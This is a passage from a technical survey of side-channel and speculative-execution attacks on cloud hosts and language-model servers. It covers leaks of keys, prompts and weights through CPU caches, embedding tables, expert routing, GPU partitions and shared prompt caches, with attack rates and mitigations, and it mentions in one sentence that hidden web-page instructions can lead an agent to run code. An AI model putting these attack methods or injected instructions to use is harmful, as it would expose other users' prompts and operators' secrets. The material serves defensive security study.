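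On Amazon's cloud, the attack revealed that two victim machines existed but could not read their data. Amazon's hypervisor leaves customers' memory out of its own address space, so a speculative read cannot fetch it. Saidi therefore states in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers' data is not at risk. Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) are a little more cautious in *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*. They found the hypervisor's record of a victim machine in an unexpected part of the address space and did not establish whether any customer memory was still mapped in such places. Host data can also help an attacker exploit another bug.

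Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during several months of work, although Google had run a system to look for certain L1 Terminal Fault attacks since 2018. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud bug programme had given. Both companies installed a patch that removes the gadget, which Google had missed in 2020 when it tried to remove every such gadget from KVM. Google has since also started keeping sensitive data out of the hypervisor's normal address space on the vulnerable machines.

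### Attacks on newer processors

L1TF Reloaded needs an old Intel processor, but replacing those processors does not end the problem. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on hosts using Spectre variant 2, in which the attacker trains the branch predictor to misdirect a victim. The victim was QEMU, an ordinary program that works alongside KVM and imitates disks, network cards and other devices for a virtual machine. The attack leaked 32 bytes per second from an unmodified QEMU process on an AMD Zen 4 host, according to the paper's abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering (2025). The exposed data included disk encryption keys.

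Extracting such a key took about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. The attack could read about 35,000 bytes in that time, far more than a key contains, so it must spend nearly all of the time finding the key. The damage is limited because the QEMU process belongs to the attacker's own virtual machine. The process may hold the host's secrets, but it does not normally hold another tenant's prompts.

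Linux already flushed the branch predictor when a processor switched from one program to another, but the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* page explains that a processor can go from a virtual machine to its QEMU process without such a switch. The fix adds a flush before QEMU first runs after a potentially hostile virtual machine. The kernel skips this flush when it can handle a request without QEMU, which limits the slowdown. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%.

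*Branch Target Reuse*, which the Amsterdam group VUSec published in September 2026, describes an attack that exploits just-in-time compilers. These compilers turn a program into machine code while it runs, and reuse the memory of code they no longer need. The processor ensures that it runs the new instructions, but it can keep predictions that it learned from the old ones. In the main exploit, an attacker installs a small filter program in the Linux kernel and runs it, so that the processor learns where it begins. The attacker then replaces it with a second program that occupies the same memory. At the next call, the processor speculatively jumps to where the old program began, which is now in the middle of an instruction. The bytes from that point on decode as a gadget.

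The exploit reads 8 bytes per second of arbitrary memory on recent Intel processors despite all the enabled mitigations. OpenNET's *BTR* (2026) reports that the attack took three to five minutes to extract the administrator's password hash from Ubuntu 24.04 in its default configuration. The researchers estimated a rate of tens of bytes per second in Firefox, but did not build a complete browser attack. In GraalVM, an Oracle product with a sandbox for untrusted code, the engine's own activity erased the predictions before the attacker could use them. Linux now flushes the predictor on every core when a filter program reuses an earlier one's memory, and avoids such reuse where possible. Oracle has also deployed a fix.

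### What the defences separate

Flushing separates customers in time by removing one customer's traces from a cache or predictor before another's code runs. It works only if the flush is complete and happens every time it is needed. VMScape exploited a missing flush. *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* (Wikner, 2024) describes an incomplete flush on two Intel designs, where faulty internal code left some return predictions in place after the instruction that should have erased them all. The Hacker News reported in August 2026 that an unprivileged Linux program can time a hardware interrupt to arrive just after the processor has cleaned its predictor, and so poison the predictor again before the kernel uses it.

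Hardware that keeps the kernel's predictions apart from those of ordinary programs avoids many flushes, but this separation has also failed. *Branch Privilege Injection*, by Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, showed that predictor updates can arrive late, which breaks the separation between privilege levels. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes Intel processors on which simple jumps could train the predictions for indirect branches, which designers had assumed was impossible. One exploit read kernel memory at 17 KB/s, about 500 times as fast as VMScape, and the flaw also broke the separation between virtual machines and the hypervisor.

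Core scheduling stops different customers from using the two threads of a core at the same time. To protect the hypervisor too, the host would have to halt one thread whenever the hypervisor runs on the other. Hertogh and colleagues describe the overhead as major, and neither Google nor Amazon did this. Turning off the second thread altogether also loses the extra work it would have done. A research design called Quarantine runs the hypervisor and the customers on separate cores, but its designers did not report its performance with more than one virtual machine.

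Another defence is to remove customers' memory from the hypervisor's address space, which does not depend on clearing every trace. This stopped L1TF Reloaded on Amazon's cloud, and Hertogh and colleagues describe the slowdown as small. Deciding what counts as secret is difficult, because the hypervisor has to keep its own data mapped and cannot easily do without the shared buffers that carry disk and network data.

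A dedicated machine serves only one customer, which removes the hostile neighbour whatever flaws the processor has. The extra cost depends on how much of the machine the customer needs. The Google host in the Amsterdam test had 96 virtual processors and each victim used two, so a customer who needed only two would have to rent 48 times as many. A large model may occupy all the accelerators in a machine anyway, in which case exclusive use adds little to the cost. The customer still has to trust the provider, and exclusive use does not separate the customer's own users from each other.

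### What an attacker could take from a model server

The host memory of a model server may contain:

- the private key with which the server proves its identity, and passwords or tokens for storage and other services;
- prompts and answers, both as text and as token numbers, together with any conversation histories or logs that the software keeps in memory;
- the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while the server copies them from disk to the accelerator, and sometimes afterwards, because operating systems keep recently read files in spare memory;
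- parts of the KV cache that the service has moved out of the accelerator to save space.

The accelerator's memory holds the weights in use, most of the KV cache, and the token IDs and intermediate results of the current batch. The attacks above do not normally reach any of this data, because they depend on the CPU loading data into its own caches, and a CPU usually does not cache accelerator memory. Some designs, such as Nvidia's Grace Hopper, do let the CPU cache the GPU's memory, so it is less clear whether the data is out of reach there.

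The table gives the time each attack would need at its published rate, excluding the time to locate the data. The weights are for a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The rates come from different machines and kinds of memory, so the table compares speeds and does not show that every attack can reach every item.

| Attack | Rate | 32-byte key | 8,000-byte prompt | 140 GB of weights |
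|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown, without repairs | 503 KB/s | Under 1 ms | 16 ms | 3 days |
| Training Solo | 17 KB/s | 2 ms | Half a second | 95 days |
| VMScape | 32 B/s | 1 second | 4 minutes | 139 years |
| Branch Target Reuse | 8 B/s | 4 seconds | 17 minutes | 555 years |
| L1TF Reloaded | 1 B/s | 32 seconds | 2.2 hours | 4,400 years |

Keys are the obvious target because they are short and often stay in memory for as long as the server runs, so an attacker can spend a day finding one. Unless the service keeps the conversation, a prompt may disappear from memory within seconds of the answer, before a slow attack has read much of it.

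Weights are too large to steal with most of these attacks, and they may be in host memory only briefly. If a server loads them at 2 GB/s, they pass through in 70 seconds, and even Meltdown would copy only about 35 MB in that time, or 0.025% of the total. If they stay in host memory, an attacker could divide the work among many machines, since every copy of the model is the same. A thousand machines, each reading 32 bytes per second, would need about 51 days, and each would have to share a vulnerable host with a copy of the model. Stealing a storage password from host memory and downloading the weights at full speed would be far easier.

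A server's exposure depends partly on its age. L1TF Reloaded succeeded on Google's N1 machines, the family to which customers can attach older GPUs such as the T4 and V100. Hosts for the latest accelerators generally have newer processors that are immune to L1 Terminal Fault, though they may still be vulnerable to some of the branch-prediction attacks.

### Servers that run no outsiders' code

An operator might answer that customers of a model server send it text, not programs, so they have no way to carry out any of these attacks. The full argument is:

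1. A transient-execution attack requires the attacker to run code on the victim's physical machine.
2. The model server runs only its operator's code and treats prompts as data.
3. Nobody else runs code on that machine.
4. Therefore nobody can use such an attack against the server.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be false. The premise that nobody else runs code on the machine is false on any shared cloud host, where another customer can rent a virtual machine, as the Amsterdam researchers did. The researchers see little danger to ordinary computer users, since an attacker who can already run code on someone's machine usually has easier options. Cloud providers are different because, in words quoted by Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025), "their business model is to provide remote code execution as a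 service".

A model server may run code that its operator didn't write. Many chat assistants let users run programs for data analysis, and AI agents write and run their own code. A user can ask for a particular program, and hidden instructions on a web page may lead an agent to write one. Code in a container shares the host's kernel, and a flaw such as Branch Target Reuse may let it read memory outside the container. Running the code on separate machines protects the model server, but different users' programs may still share those machines.

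*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly separation inside a sandbox can fail. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' scripts close to their users, runs thousands of customers' scripts in a single process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. Cloudflare knew that this design was exposed to Spectre attacks, so it froze the clock while a script was computing, prevented scripts from using a second thread as a timer, and moved suspicious scripts into separate processes.

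The researchers, some of whom work at Cloudflare, got past all three measures. Their script kept a network connection open to another program and requested the time from it before and after each measurement. The resolution was about 1 millisecond, thousands of times too coarse to detect a single cache miss, so they used the state of one cache line to trigger a long chain of further misses and repeated this until the total delay was measurable. Handling the network messages also changed the processor statistics that Cloudflare's detector relied on, which made the attack look harmless. Another feature let the script run for more than 20 hours instead of the usual maximum of 30 seconds.

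The attack stole a login token from another script, which the researchers also controlled, at up to 12 bits per second with 99.16% accuracy. An earlier attack on the same service leaked 2 bits per minute. At 12 bits per second, a 32-byte key would take 21 seconds to steal and an 8,000-byte prompt about an hour and a half. Cloudflare responded by improving the detector, restricting the addresses that a script can reach speculatively, and using a processor feature that locks each customer's memory with a separate protection key. The company cautioned that the address restriction, part of the V8 Sandbox, is not a complete fix for Spectre (Jungco, 2026, *Remote Spectre Attack Leaks Cloudflare Worker JWT*).

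An attacker can sometimes read secrets from a server without running their own code on it. NetSpectre, which Schwarz and colleagues published in 2018, uses only network requests. The attacker's requests trigger Spectre variant 1 in the server's own code, which speculatively reads a secret bit and leaves a trace. A further request makes the server run other code whose duration depends on that trace, and the attacker times the reply. The timing differences are tiny, so reading each bit takes a very large number of requests.

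On a local network, NetSpectre leaked 15 bits per hour through the cache. It reached 60 bits per hour by using the processor's wide arithmetic unit, which is slower to respond after being idle. At the higher rate, leaking a 32-byte key takes 4.3 hours, an 8,000-byte prompt 44 days, and 140 GB of weights about two million years. The attack also needs suitable gadgets in code that network requests can reach. For an operator who rents whole machines and runs users' programs elsewhere, the remaining danger from transient execution is therefore mainly to keys that stay in memory for a long time.

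### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant for customers who do not want to trust the cloud provider's hypervisor. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot read, and gives the customer signed evidence of what software the machine started with. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, Intel's is TDX, and Nvidia offers a matching mode on GPUs such as the H100.

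Encrypting a customer's memory helps against attacks that trick the hypervisor into reading it, since under AMD's scheme the hypervisor gets only encrypted data. Root (2025), in the Kaspersky blog post *Virtual-machine escape*, counts AMD's encryption as additional protection against VMScape. But the processor has to decrypt data to compute with it, so the data is unencrypted in the CPU caches, and encryption does not hide which cache lines a program uses.

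The vendors cover only some side channels. AMD's 2020 white paper on SEV-SNP describes optional protection against attackers who train the branch predictor, but says that SEV-SNP does not prevent Prime+Probe. AMD leaves that defense to programmers, who should write sensitive code so that its memory accesses do not depend on secrets. Nvidia switches off the GPU's performance counters in confidential mode because they could serve as a side channel. Neither measure changes how long a model takes to answer, and anyone on the network can still measure that time.

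### Use by criminals and states

No public report documents criminals or a state stealing data from a cloud with a transient-execution attack. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the Workers flaw in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News, and Root considers a real attack with VMScape on modern servers unlikely. These attacks take expert knowledge and a lot of preparation, and attackers can usually get in more easily with stolen passwords or ordinary software bugs. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because Google and Amazon did not notice L1TF Reloaded even though they knew the researchers were running it.

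## Leaks through the processor that runs the model

An attacker can spy on a model's users without exploiting speculative execution. The attacker runs a program on the same machine that times its own memory reads or calculations while the model runs. The delays reveal which part of a table, or which part of the chip, the model has just used. If that depends on the user's words, the attacker learns something about those words.

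### The embedding table

To look up a token in the embedding table, software reads the token's row, so the address it reads depends on the token. Multiplying the table by a vector that has a 1 at the token's position and zeros elsewhere would give the same result, but software skips that multiplication. If each row holds 4,096 numbers of two bytes, row 500 starts 500 × 8,192 bytes into the table, and the model reads it only for token 500. The answer leaks as well as the prompt, because the model takes each token it generates as input for the next one.

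Gao and colleagues tested this leak on desktop computers. Their spy program uses Flush+Reload to check one address in every row, or more than 30,000 for a typical older model. A standard version of the attack failed on a recent Intel processor, the i9-13900K, which detects lists of memory addresses and loads in advance whatever they point to. As a result, nearly every row looked used, with about 5.6 million false hits per second. The researchers got around this by storing each address as a distance from a starting point, which the processor does not treat as an address.

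In the recording, a prompt appears as a dense burst of hits because prefill looks up all its tokens almost at once. The answer's tokens then produce hits at regular intervals, about 10 milliseconds apart in one test. This regularity helps to correct errors, since a hit between the expected times is probably noise and a gap where a hit was expected probably means a missed token. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on simulated recordings to make these corrections. The burst reveals the prompt's tokens but not their order, so a second language model arranges them, using the reconstructed answer as a guide.

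Across five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters, the reconstructed answers matched the originals in 94.8% of characters on average, and the reconstructed prompts in 82.7%. Accuracy was much lower for long prompts. In one set of questions with prompts of around 200 tokens, only about a third of the characters matched.

The researchers also counted a reconstruction as a success if its meaning was close enough to the original, with a threshold taken from a survey of 100 people. By this measure 99.9% of prompts leaked, but the measure is generous. In a separate test, the second language model guessed the prompt from the reconstructed answer alone and still succeeded 95.8% of the time. Adding the prompt's own tokens from the cache raised the character match from 55% to 76%, and this increase is a better guide to how much the prompt's lookups reveal.

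Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, watched the same table while the model ran on a GPU. A spy that watches more rows covers more of the vocabulary but takes longer to check them all. A slow spy misses hits, because the model reads so much other data that it soon pushes a row out of the cache. From a single recording, they recovered up to 40% of the tokens in English text, but 80% to 90% of an API key (a password that one program uses to access another). The rate was higher for keys because they contain only a limited set of tokens, so the spy can check all of them quickly.

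Both attacks fail if the table is in the GPU's own memory, out of reach of the CPU's caches. Weiss and colleagues argue that this is common because the whole model often fits on the GPU. Tests by Gao and colleagues suggest otherwise for popular desktop software, since nine of ten programs still did the lookup on the CPU with default settings and a GPU in use. Only Hugging Face's Transformers library did it on the GPU. Loading a private copy of the model file removes the sharing that the spy relies on. In one program, this made loading 17% slower and used nearly a third more memory when several copies of the model ran at once.

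### Turning tokens back into text

Moving the embedding table to the GPU does not stop the attack by Weiss and colleagues, because detokenising stays on the CPU. Prime+Probe limits the spy, however, because it shows only which of the level 1 cache's 64 sets a lookup has touched.

Suppose the table starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page and each entry takes E bytes. The lookup for token number r then touches this cache set:

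set = ⌊(r × E mod 4,096) / 64⌋

With 32-byte entries, token 1,000 falls in set 52, along with tokens 1,001, 1,128, 1,129 and hundreds of others. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens puts about 500 tokens in each set, and one of 128,000 puts about 2,000. A single measurement therefore can't identify a token. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify tokens from single measurements, it was right less than 1% of the time.

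They recover text from the sequence instead.

1. Flush+Reload on the tokeniser code signals the start of a lookup. In a test with 1.2 million lookups, this caught 97.7% of them, with no false alarms.
2. It measures all 64 cache sets, from 8 to 23 microseconds after the signal on one of the test machines.
3. Software sorts the measurement into one of 64 groups of tokens that leave similar traces.
4. A language model translates the sequence of groups into text. Many tokens fit each group, but few combinations of them make a sensible sentence.

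Besides sharing a core with the victim, the spy must first learn which tokens leave which traces by sending prompts to the model. This takes about six minutes with 250 prompts designed for the purpose. Some 7,650 ordinary-looking prompts work about as well but take three hours. The spy must repeat this step whenever the model's process restarts, because the traces change.

Weiss and colleagues used another language model to test whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. For complete answers, the reconstructions matched by this test in 57% to 87% of general conversations and 60% to 93% of medical ones, depending on the computer, the software and the model. The test was lenient. It accepted one reconstruction about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, apparently because the rest of the sentence was right.

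These tests also used simulated recordings of conversations. The researchers measured each token many times in isolation, then joined the measurements to match existing texts. When they attacked a live copy of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that people run on their own machines, the success rate for the opening of an answer was 30%, compared with 62% in the corresponding laboratory test. On a newer laptop processor, the laboratory rate fell to between 32% and 38%. The attack works on real systems, but it recovers the subject of an answer more reliably than the exact words.

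### Which experts a model uses

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, uses 6 of 64 experts per token in each of its 26 mixture-of-experts layers. This saves computation but makes the model's memory use and running time depend on the text.

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, found that an observer can learn a good deal about prompts and responses from the model's choice of experts. During prefill, the observer can learn only how many of the prompt's tokens went to each expert. Even so, the counts for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia differed clearly for 353 of the model's 1,664 experts. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are closer in meaning, they differed clearly for 85 experts. During decode, the observer can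 see which experts handled each token. Ding and colleagues report inferring private details in synthetic patient records with 99.8% success and reconstructing 92.8% of the model's responses.

On a CPU, the spy program has to share a core and the model's software library with the victim. On a GPU, it also needs the chip's performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is. By default, Nvidia lets only administrators read these counters, so an ordinary customer could not carry out the GPU attack.

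### A matrix unit that goes to sleep

Processors save energy by cutting power to parts that are not in use, a technique called power gating. A powered-off part takes time to turn back on, so a program can detect whether a shared part was used recently by timing one operation on it.

*GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large delay of this kind in AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit that Intel builds into the cores of its recent Xeon server processors. A multiplication takes about 50 cycles if the unit is awake. After progressively longer idle periods, it takes about 600, 6,000, 9,000 and 20,000 cycles. The last figure is around 10 microseconds, roughly a hundred times the gap between a cache hit and a miss. The delay persisted when the researchers fixed the processor's frequency or changed the numbers being multiplied, and the chip's power consumption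 fell in matching steps.

The attacker runs a program on the same core as the model, lets the model process an input, and then times an AMX multiplication in the attacking program. If the multiplication is fast, the model used AMX a moment ago. This matters for models that do more work on some inputs than on others, such as early-exit networks, which stop halfway if they are already confident of their answer. In one small image classifier, the attack detected early exits with 99.7% accuracy, even though the short and long routes took essentially the same total time.

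A model's confidence can also reveal whether a text was in its training set, since models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. Kalyanapu and colleagues used early exits in a 24-layer language model to guess this and were right 81% of the time. They flagged 78% of the texts that were in the set and 16% of those that were not. The attack is less useful when few of the candidate texts were in the training set. If 10 out of 1,000 were, it would flag about 8 of them along with 158 others, so only about one flag in twenty would be correct.

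Their method for mixtures of experts depends on the experts differing in size. In a test model with just two experts, they identified the chosen one with 100% accuracy when one had 24 layers and the other had 16 or fewer. With a difference of four layers the accuracy was 82%, and with two it was 46%, no better than guessing. The experts within a layer of a large language model normally have the same size, so there is little difference for this method to measure.

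The wake-up delay also appeared when AMX ran inside an SGX enclave, a protected area that Intel designed to keep a program's data secret even from the operating system. An enclave hides memory contents but not the core's power state, so a program outside it can detect when the protected model uses AMX.

The delay can also carry data for other attacks. On a busy production network, the researchers used it in a NetSpectre-style attack that leaked one bit every 15 seconds, so a 32-byte key would take about an hour. The original NetSpectre used an older arithmetic unit with a wake-up delay of only about 150 cycles, and it could not reliably send a single byte on the same network. The AMX version needs victim code whose speculative use of AMX depends on the secret.

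Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that blocks the variants with the longest delays. Keeping AMX powered on all the time would remove the signal completely but use up to 12% more power. Powering it down between operations would make programs about 35% slower.

### Arithmetic that depends on the numbers

In the first timing attacks on neural networks, the secret was the model itself. *Cache Telepathy* showed in 2018 that a spy could work out a network's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. Software multiplies large matrices in blocks, so the sizes of the matrices determine how often each part of the multiplication code runs. By watching that code in the cache, the spy can estimate the sizes and from them the layers. For VGG, a well-known image classifier, this reduced more than 10^35 possible architectures to 16. The attack still matters for closed models,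 but not for models with published weights, because their architecture is already public.

Other early attacks recovered the weights by exploiting calculations that take longer with certain numbers, especially very small ones. In the standard 32-bit format, the smallest positive number with full precision is 2^−126, or about 10^−38. Smaller nonzero numbers are called subnormal, and many processors handle them slowly. *BlackJack* (2023) reports that an x86 processor takes 124 cycles for a multiplication with a subnormal result, compared with 10 for a normal one.

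An attacker who controls the input x to a network's first layer can use this to find a weight w. The attacker lowers x until the multiplication w × x suddenly becomes slow. At that point |w| × x = 2^−126, so |w| = 2^−126 / x. If the slowdown begins at x = 2^−124, for example, the weight is 0.25 or −0.25. After recovering the first layer's weights, the attacker can move on to the next layer. The method requires timing individual multiplications, which is realistic on a small device but very hard on a chip that does thousands at once. It comes from a paper at the 57th Design Automation Conference. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) cites that paper alongside timing attacks on random forests and on models that find names in text.

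*Leaky Nets* (2021) applied a similar idea to an ATmega328P, a simple microcontroller. On this chip, the time a multiplication takes depends on the digits of the two numbers but not on their size. The time taken by ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, also depends on its input. Together, these two leaks revealed the network's weights.

More recent work has looked for the same effect in hardware built for machine learning. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that the time an AMX multiplication takes depends on the values being multiplied, and used this to learn which of a network's weights were zero. This took 50 minutes for the weights attached to 64 inputs.

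*FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) targets users' data rather than the model's weights. The attack is on a service that takes a person's identifier, fetches a private record and returns only a decision. ReLU turns many of the model's intermediate values into zeros, and how many depends on the record. On hardware that saves work on zeros, the response time therefore depends on the record too. In tests with Texas hospital data, guesses about which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone were 61% accurate on two kinds of Intel hardware and 70% accurate on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Guessing a patient's sex worked much less well, at 58% to 66%.

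Asher and colleagues describe the attack as robust over a network because the timing differences are 20,000 to 30,000 cycles. That is only about 10 microseconds on a 3 GHz processor. If network delays vary by 1 millisecond, an attacker would need about 10,000 repeated queries to measure the difference, though an attacker in the same data centre would need far fewer. The result does not show a comparable leak in a chatbot, because the largest network they tested had about a million parameters and many current language models replace ReLU with smoother functions that rarely produce an exact zero. Intel and Nvidia confirmed the findings, said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences.

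### GPUs shared between customers

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) lets a cloud provider divide one large Nvidia GPU among several customers by creating up to seven partitions. Each partition has its own computing units, its own part of the level 2 cache and its own path to memory. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which described attacks between linked GPUs, suggested this kind of partitioning as a remedy.

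The partitioning is incomplete. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) reports that all partitions still share the last level of the TLB, a cache of recent virtual-to-physical address translations. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) notes that this sharing allows covert channels between partitions. A covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, so this flaw alone does not expose an ordinary customer.

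*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack that spies on another customer without that customer's cooperation. It uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chip, the GH200, whose GPU can read the CPU's memory directly. Hardware counters record how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory, and after 256 reads the driver moves the data to the GPU. All MIG partitions share one driver. The attacker repeatedly triggers moves of its own data and times them, and a move takes longer when the driver is busy with another customer's work.

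Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the pattern of delays to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with around 90% accuracy, and to estimate the length of the neighbour's prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average. Nvidia acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse and, it says, customers who distrust each other do not share the NVLink connection. The researchers reply that their attack requires only a shared driver. Their objection is fair where a provider separates customers by containers, and they found no stronger form of separation available for MIG on the GH200.

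Giving each customer a whole GPU doesn't fully solve the problem either, because GPUs in one server may use the same host memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had one GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in that memory. The reads slowed down when a model on another GPU wrote to host memory, and the delay depended mainly on how many different memory pages the model touched. At a constant 4 GB/s, writing to many pages added about 80 nanoseconds to each read, while reusing a few pages added almost nothing.

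The reads stay slow for as long as the model is generating, so the attacker can estimate the length of the answer. Estimated and true lengths had a rank correlation of 0.99. Some models refuse requests in a sentence or two but answer others at length, and for these the attacker could detect refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy. However, the attack failed on about a third of newly started models, and it works only if a model writes to host memory continuously, as it may when it is too large for its GPU. Song and colleagues found no usable leak from a production setup based on vLLM, which moved data in short bursts. Placing the two customers on separate memory controllers also stopped the attack.

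### From one user to a full server

An ordinary customer could use some of the GPU attacks above to learn lengths, refusals or the identity of a model, but not text. Most of the attacks that recover text were demonstrated on computers running one conversation at a time. Commercial servers differ from these computers in ways that help the defender.

Attacks on the embedding table through the CPU cache don't work against a server that keeps the table on its accelerators. Gao and colleagues suggest that attacks on a GPU's own cache might replace them, but leave this for future work. The CPU still handles the text, but many cloud hosts don't let different customers use the same core at the same time, which prevents one customer from using the attack by Weiss and colleagues against another. The attack could still work between two programs inside one customer's virtual machine. This restriction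 affects GATEBLEED less, because the attacker and the victim can take turns on a core.

Batching mixes the traces of different users. In the tests by Weiss and colleagues, lookups were 10 to 30 milliseconds apart. A server with 100 requests in a batch may convert 100 tokens one after another at the end of each step, and lookups within 23 microseconds of each other would blur the measurement. Even a perfect recording would contain tokens from a hundred interleaved answers, which the attacker would have to separate.

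Batching hides individual requests even better in mixture-of-experts models. If 64 requests each choose 6 of 64 experts independently and evenly, the chance that a given expert is idle in a step is (58/64)^64, or about 0.2%. An attacker who knows which experts ran then learns almost nothing about any one user. The number of tokens each expert handled still reveals some information, but it is a total for the whole batch. However, batching was not designed as a defence, and it protects users least when the server has few requests.

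The strongest evidence from server processors is for leaks during the first step, turning the prompt into tokens. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues attacked a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX, a form of confidential computing. The attacker is the cloud host, which cannot read the protected memory. But it can block pages so that the processor reports each access to them, and then time reads to find out which cache lines the victim used. The tokeniser looks up pieces of the prompt in a table, largely in their original order, so the attacker can reconstruct the text from the trace of these accesses.

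Hornetz and colleagues recovered 287 of 500 questions word for word with Llama 3.2 and 316 with Gemma 3, using a single recording of each prompt. They first needed about six hours to find the table in memory. The test machine ran one small model on the CPU with a single virtual processor, so the results do not show how well the attack would work with many prompts at once. Moving the model to a GPU would not prevent the attack, because tokenisation would stay on the CPU. Another tenant on the same machine could not carry out the attack, but the host could, and TDX is supposed to protect against the host.

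## Prompt caches shared between users

When the customers of a model server share a prompt cache, the server replies faster to a prompt if another customer has recently sent one with the same beginning. Any customer who can guess that beginning can therefore check the guess by timing the reply, without running a program on the server.

### Why a match must start at the first token

Many prompts begin with the same text. An application usually puts the same instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's input, and a chat application resends the whole conversation to the model with every new message. Prefix caching lets the server skip prefill for the opening tokens that a new prompt shares with an earlier one. This saves so much computation that OpenAI discounts reused input tokens by up to 95%.

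In each layer, the model mixes information from earlier tokens into every token's vector, and the next layer computes the token's key and value from that vector. The same word therefore has different keys and values after different text. In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues give the example of "How do you do?", where the server has to store the two occurrences of "do" separately. Later tokens have no effect on earlier ones, so prompts with different endings can still share the keys and values of their common beginning. "Translate this letter into French" and "Translate this letter into Greek" can share everything except the last word, but they can share nothing if "Please" is added to the front of one of them.

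Serving engines look for matches in different ways. SGLang, an open-source engine, keeps cached prompts in a tree that branches where two prompts first differ, so it can match any number of tokens. vLLM cuts each prompt into blocks of a fixed size and looks up each block by a hash, a short value computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before it. A block matches only if every token in it is the same.

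### What a fast reply gives away

Suppose a customer has asked a server to "write to my employer about my epilepsy". An attacker sends the same words, limits the answer to one token and measures the time to first token (TTFT). If the reply is fast and the attacker has never sent this prompt before, somebody else has, though the timing does not show who.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much time a cache hit saves. Processing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 14 billion for a model with 7 billion parameters. An Nvidia A100 GPU can do at most 312 trillion operations per second, so each token takes at least 0.045 milliseconds. Reading the token's stored keys and values takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of that. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the paper estimates that each token missing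 from the cache adds 0.45 milliseconds, so a hit on 1,000 tokens saves nearly half a second.

The attack resembles Flush+Reload on a CPU cache. In both cases, the measurement puts the data into the cache. This hardly matters in Flush+Reload, because the spy can flush that one line with a single instruction and start again. Customers of a model server have no such instruction, and OpenAI offers no way to clear its cache manually. An attacker who sends the same guess twice will normally get a fast second reply even if the guess was wrong, so repeating a measurement cannot average out the noise.

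An attacker can push old entries out of the cache by sending unrelated text. On SGLang with default settings, Song and colleagues did this with 15 requests of about 200 tokens each. It took about five seconds and worked in all 10,000 tests. But clearing the cache this way also removes the victim's entry, so the attacker has to wait until the victim sends the prompt again.

### One token at a time, or a block at a time

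Suppose the attacker knows how a prompt begins but not the next ten tokens, each of which has 50 plausible candidates. If the server matches single tokens, the attacker can find them one at a time, as with the password check that stopped at the first wrong byte. This takes at most 10 × 50 = 500 guesses. If the server registers a hit only when all ten tokens match, the attacker may need 50^10 guesses, or about 10^17.

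If the unknown tokens fill whole blocks of b tokens each, the attacker needs at most (10 / b) × 50^b guesses, which is 12,500 for blocks of two and 625 million for blocks of five. SGLang matches individual tokens, so 500 guesses are enough. In *InputSnatch*, an early attack on vLLM, each block held 16 tokens, so all ten unknown tokens could fall into one block.

Large blocks protect less when the attacker knows most of their contents. If a standard form supplies 15 of the 16 tokens, 50 guesses are enough to find the remaining one. The attack in *InputSnatch* relied on such knowledge, so it worked only for prompts that followed a known template.

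The formula also assumes that the attacker has only a list of candidates. Song and colleagues used a language model to propose likely continuations, and tested a server that shares only groups of at least K tokens. Raising K from one to four reduced the recovery rate from 91.5% to 49% and increased the average number of queries per token from 215 to 471. That increase is much smaller than the formula gives, probably because a language model can often guess several ordinary words in a row.

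vLLM's own security advisory appeared in May 2025 and has the number CVE-2025-46570 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes tests of a 70-billion-parameter model on one A100, with the block size set to just two tokens. The tests measured the probability that a randomly chosen hit is faster than a randomly chosen miss, which would be 0.5 if timing revealed nothing. It was 0.99 for a match of eight tokens and 0.571 for a match of one. The advisory treats the second figure as a usable signal, but it is barely better than guessing, and a single token cannot fill a block of two.

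In these results, a hit on eight tokens is easy to see, but an attacker would still have to find the right tokens. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, and lists version 0.9.0 as the first fixed release.

### Reading prompts from the order of replies

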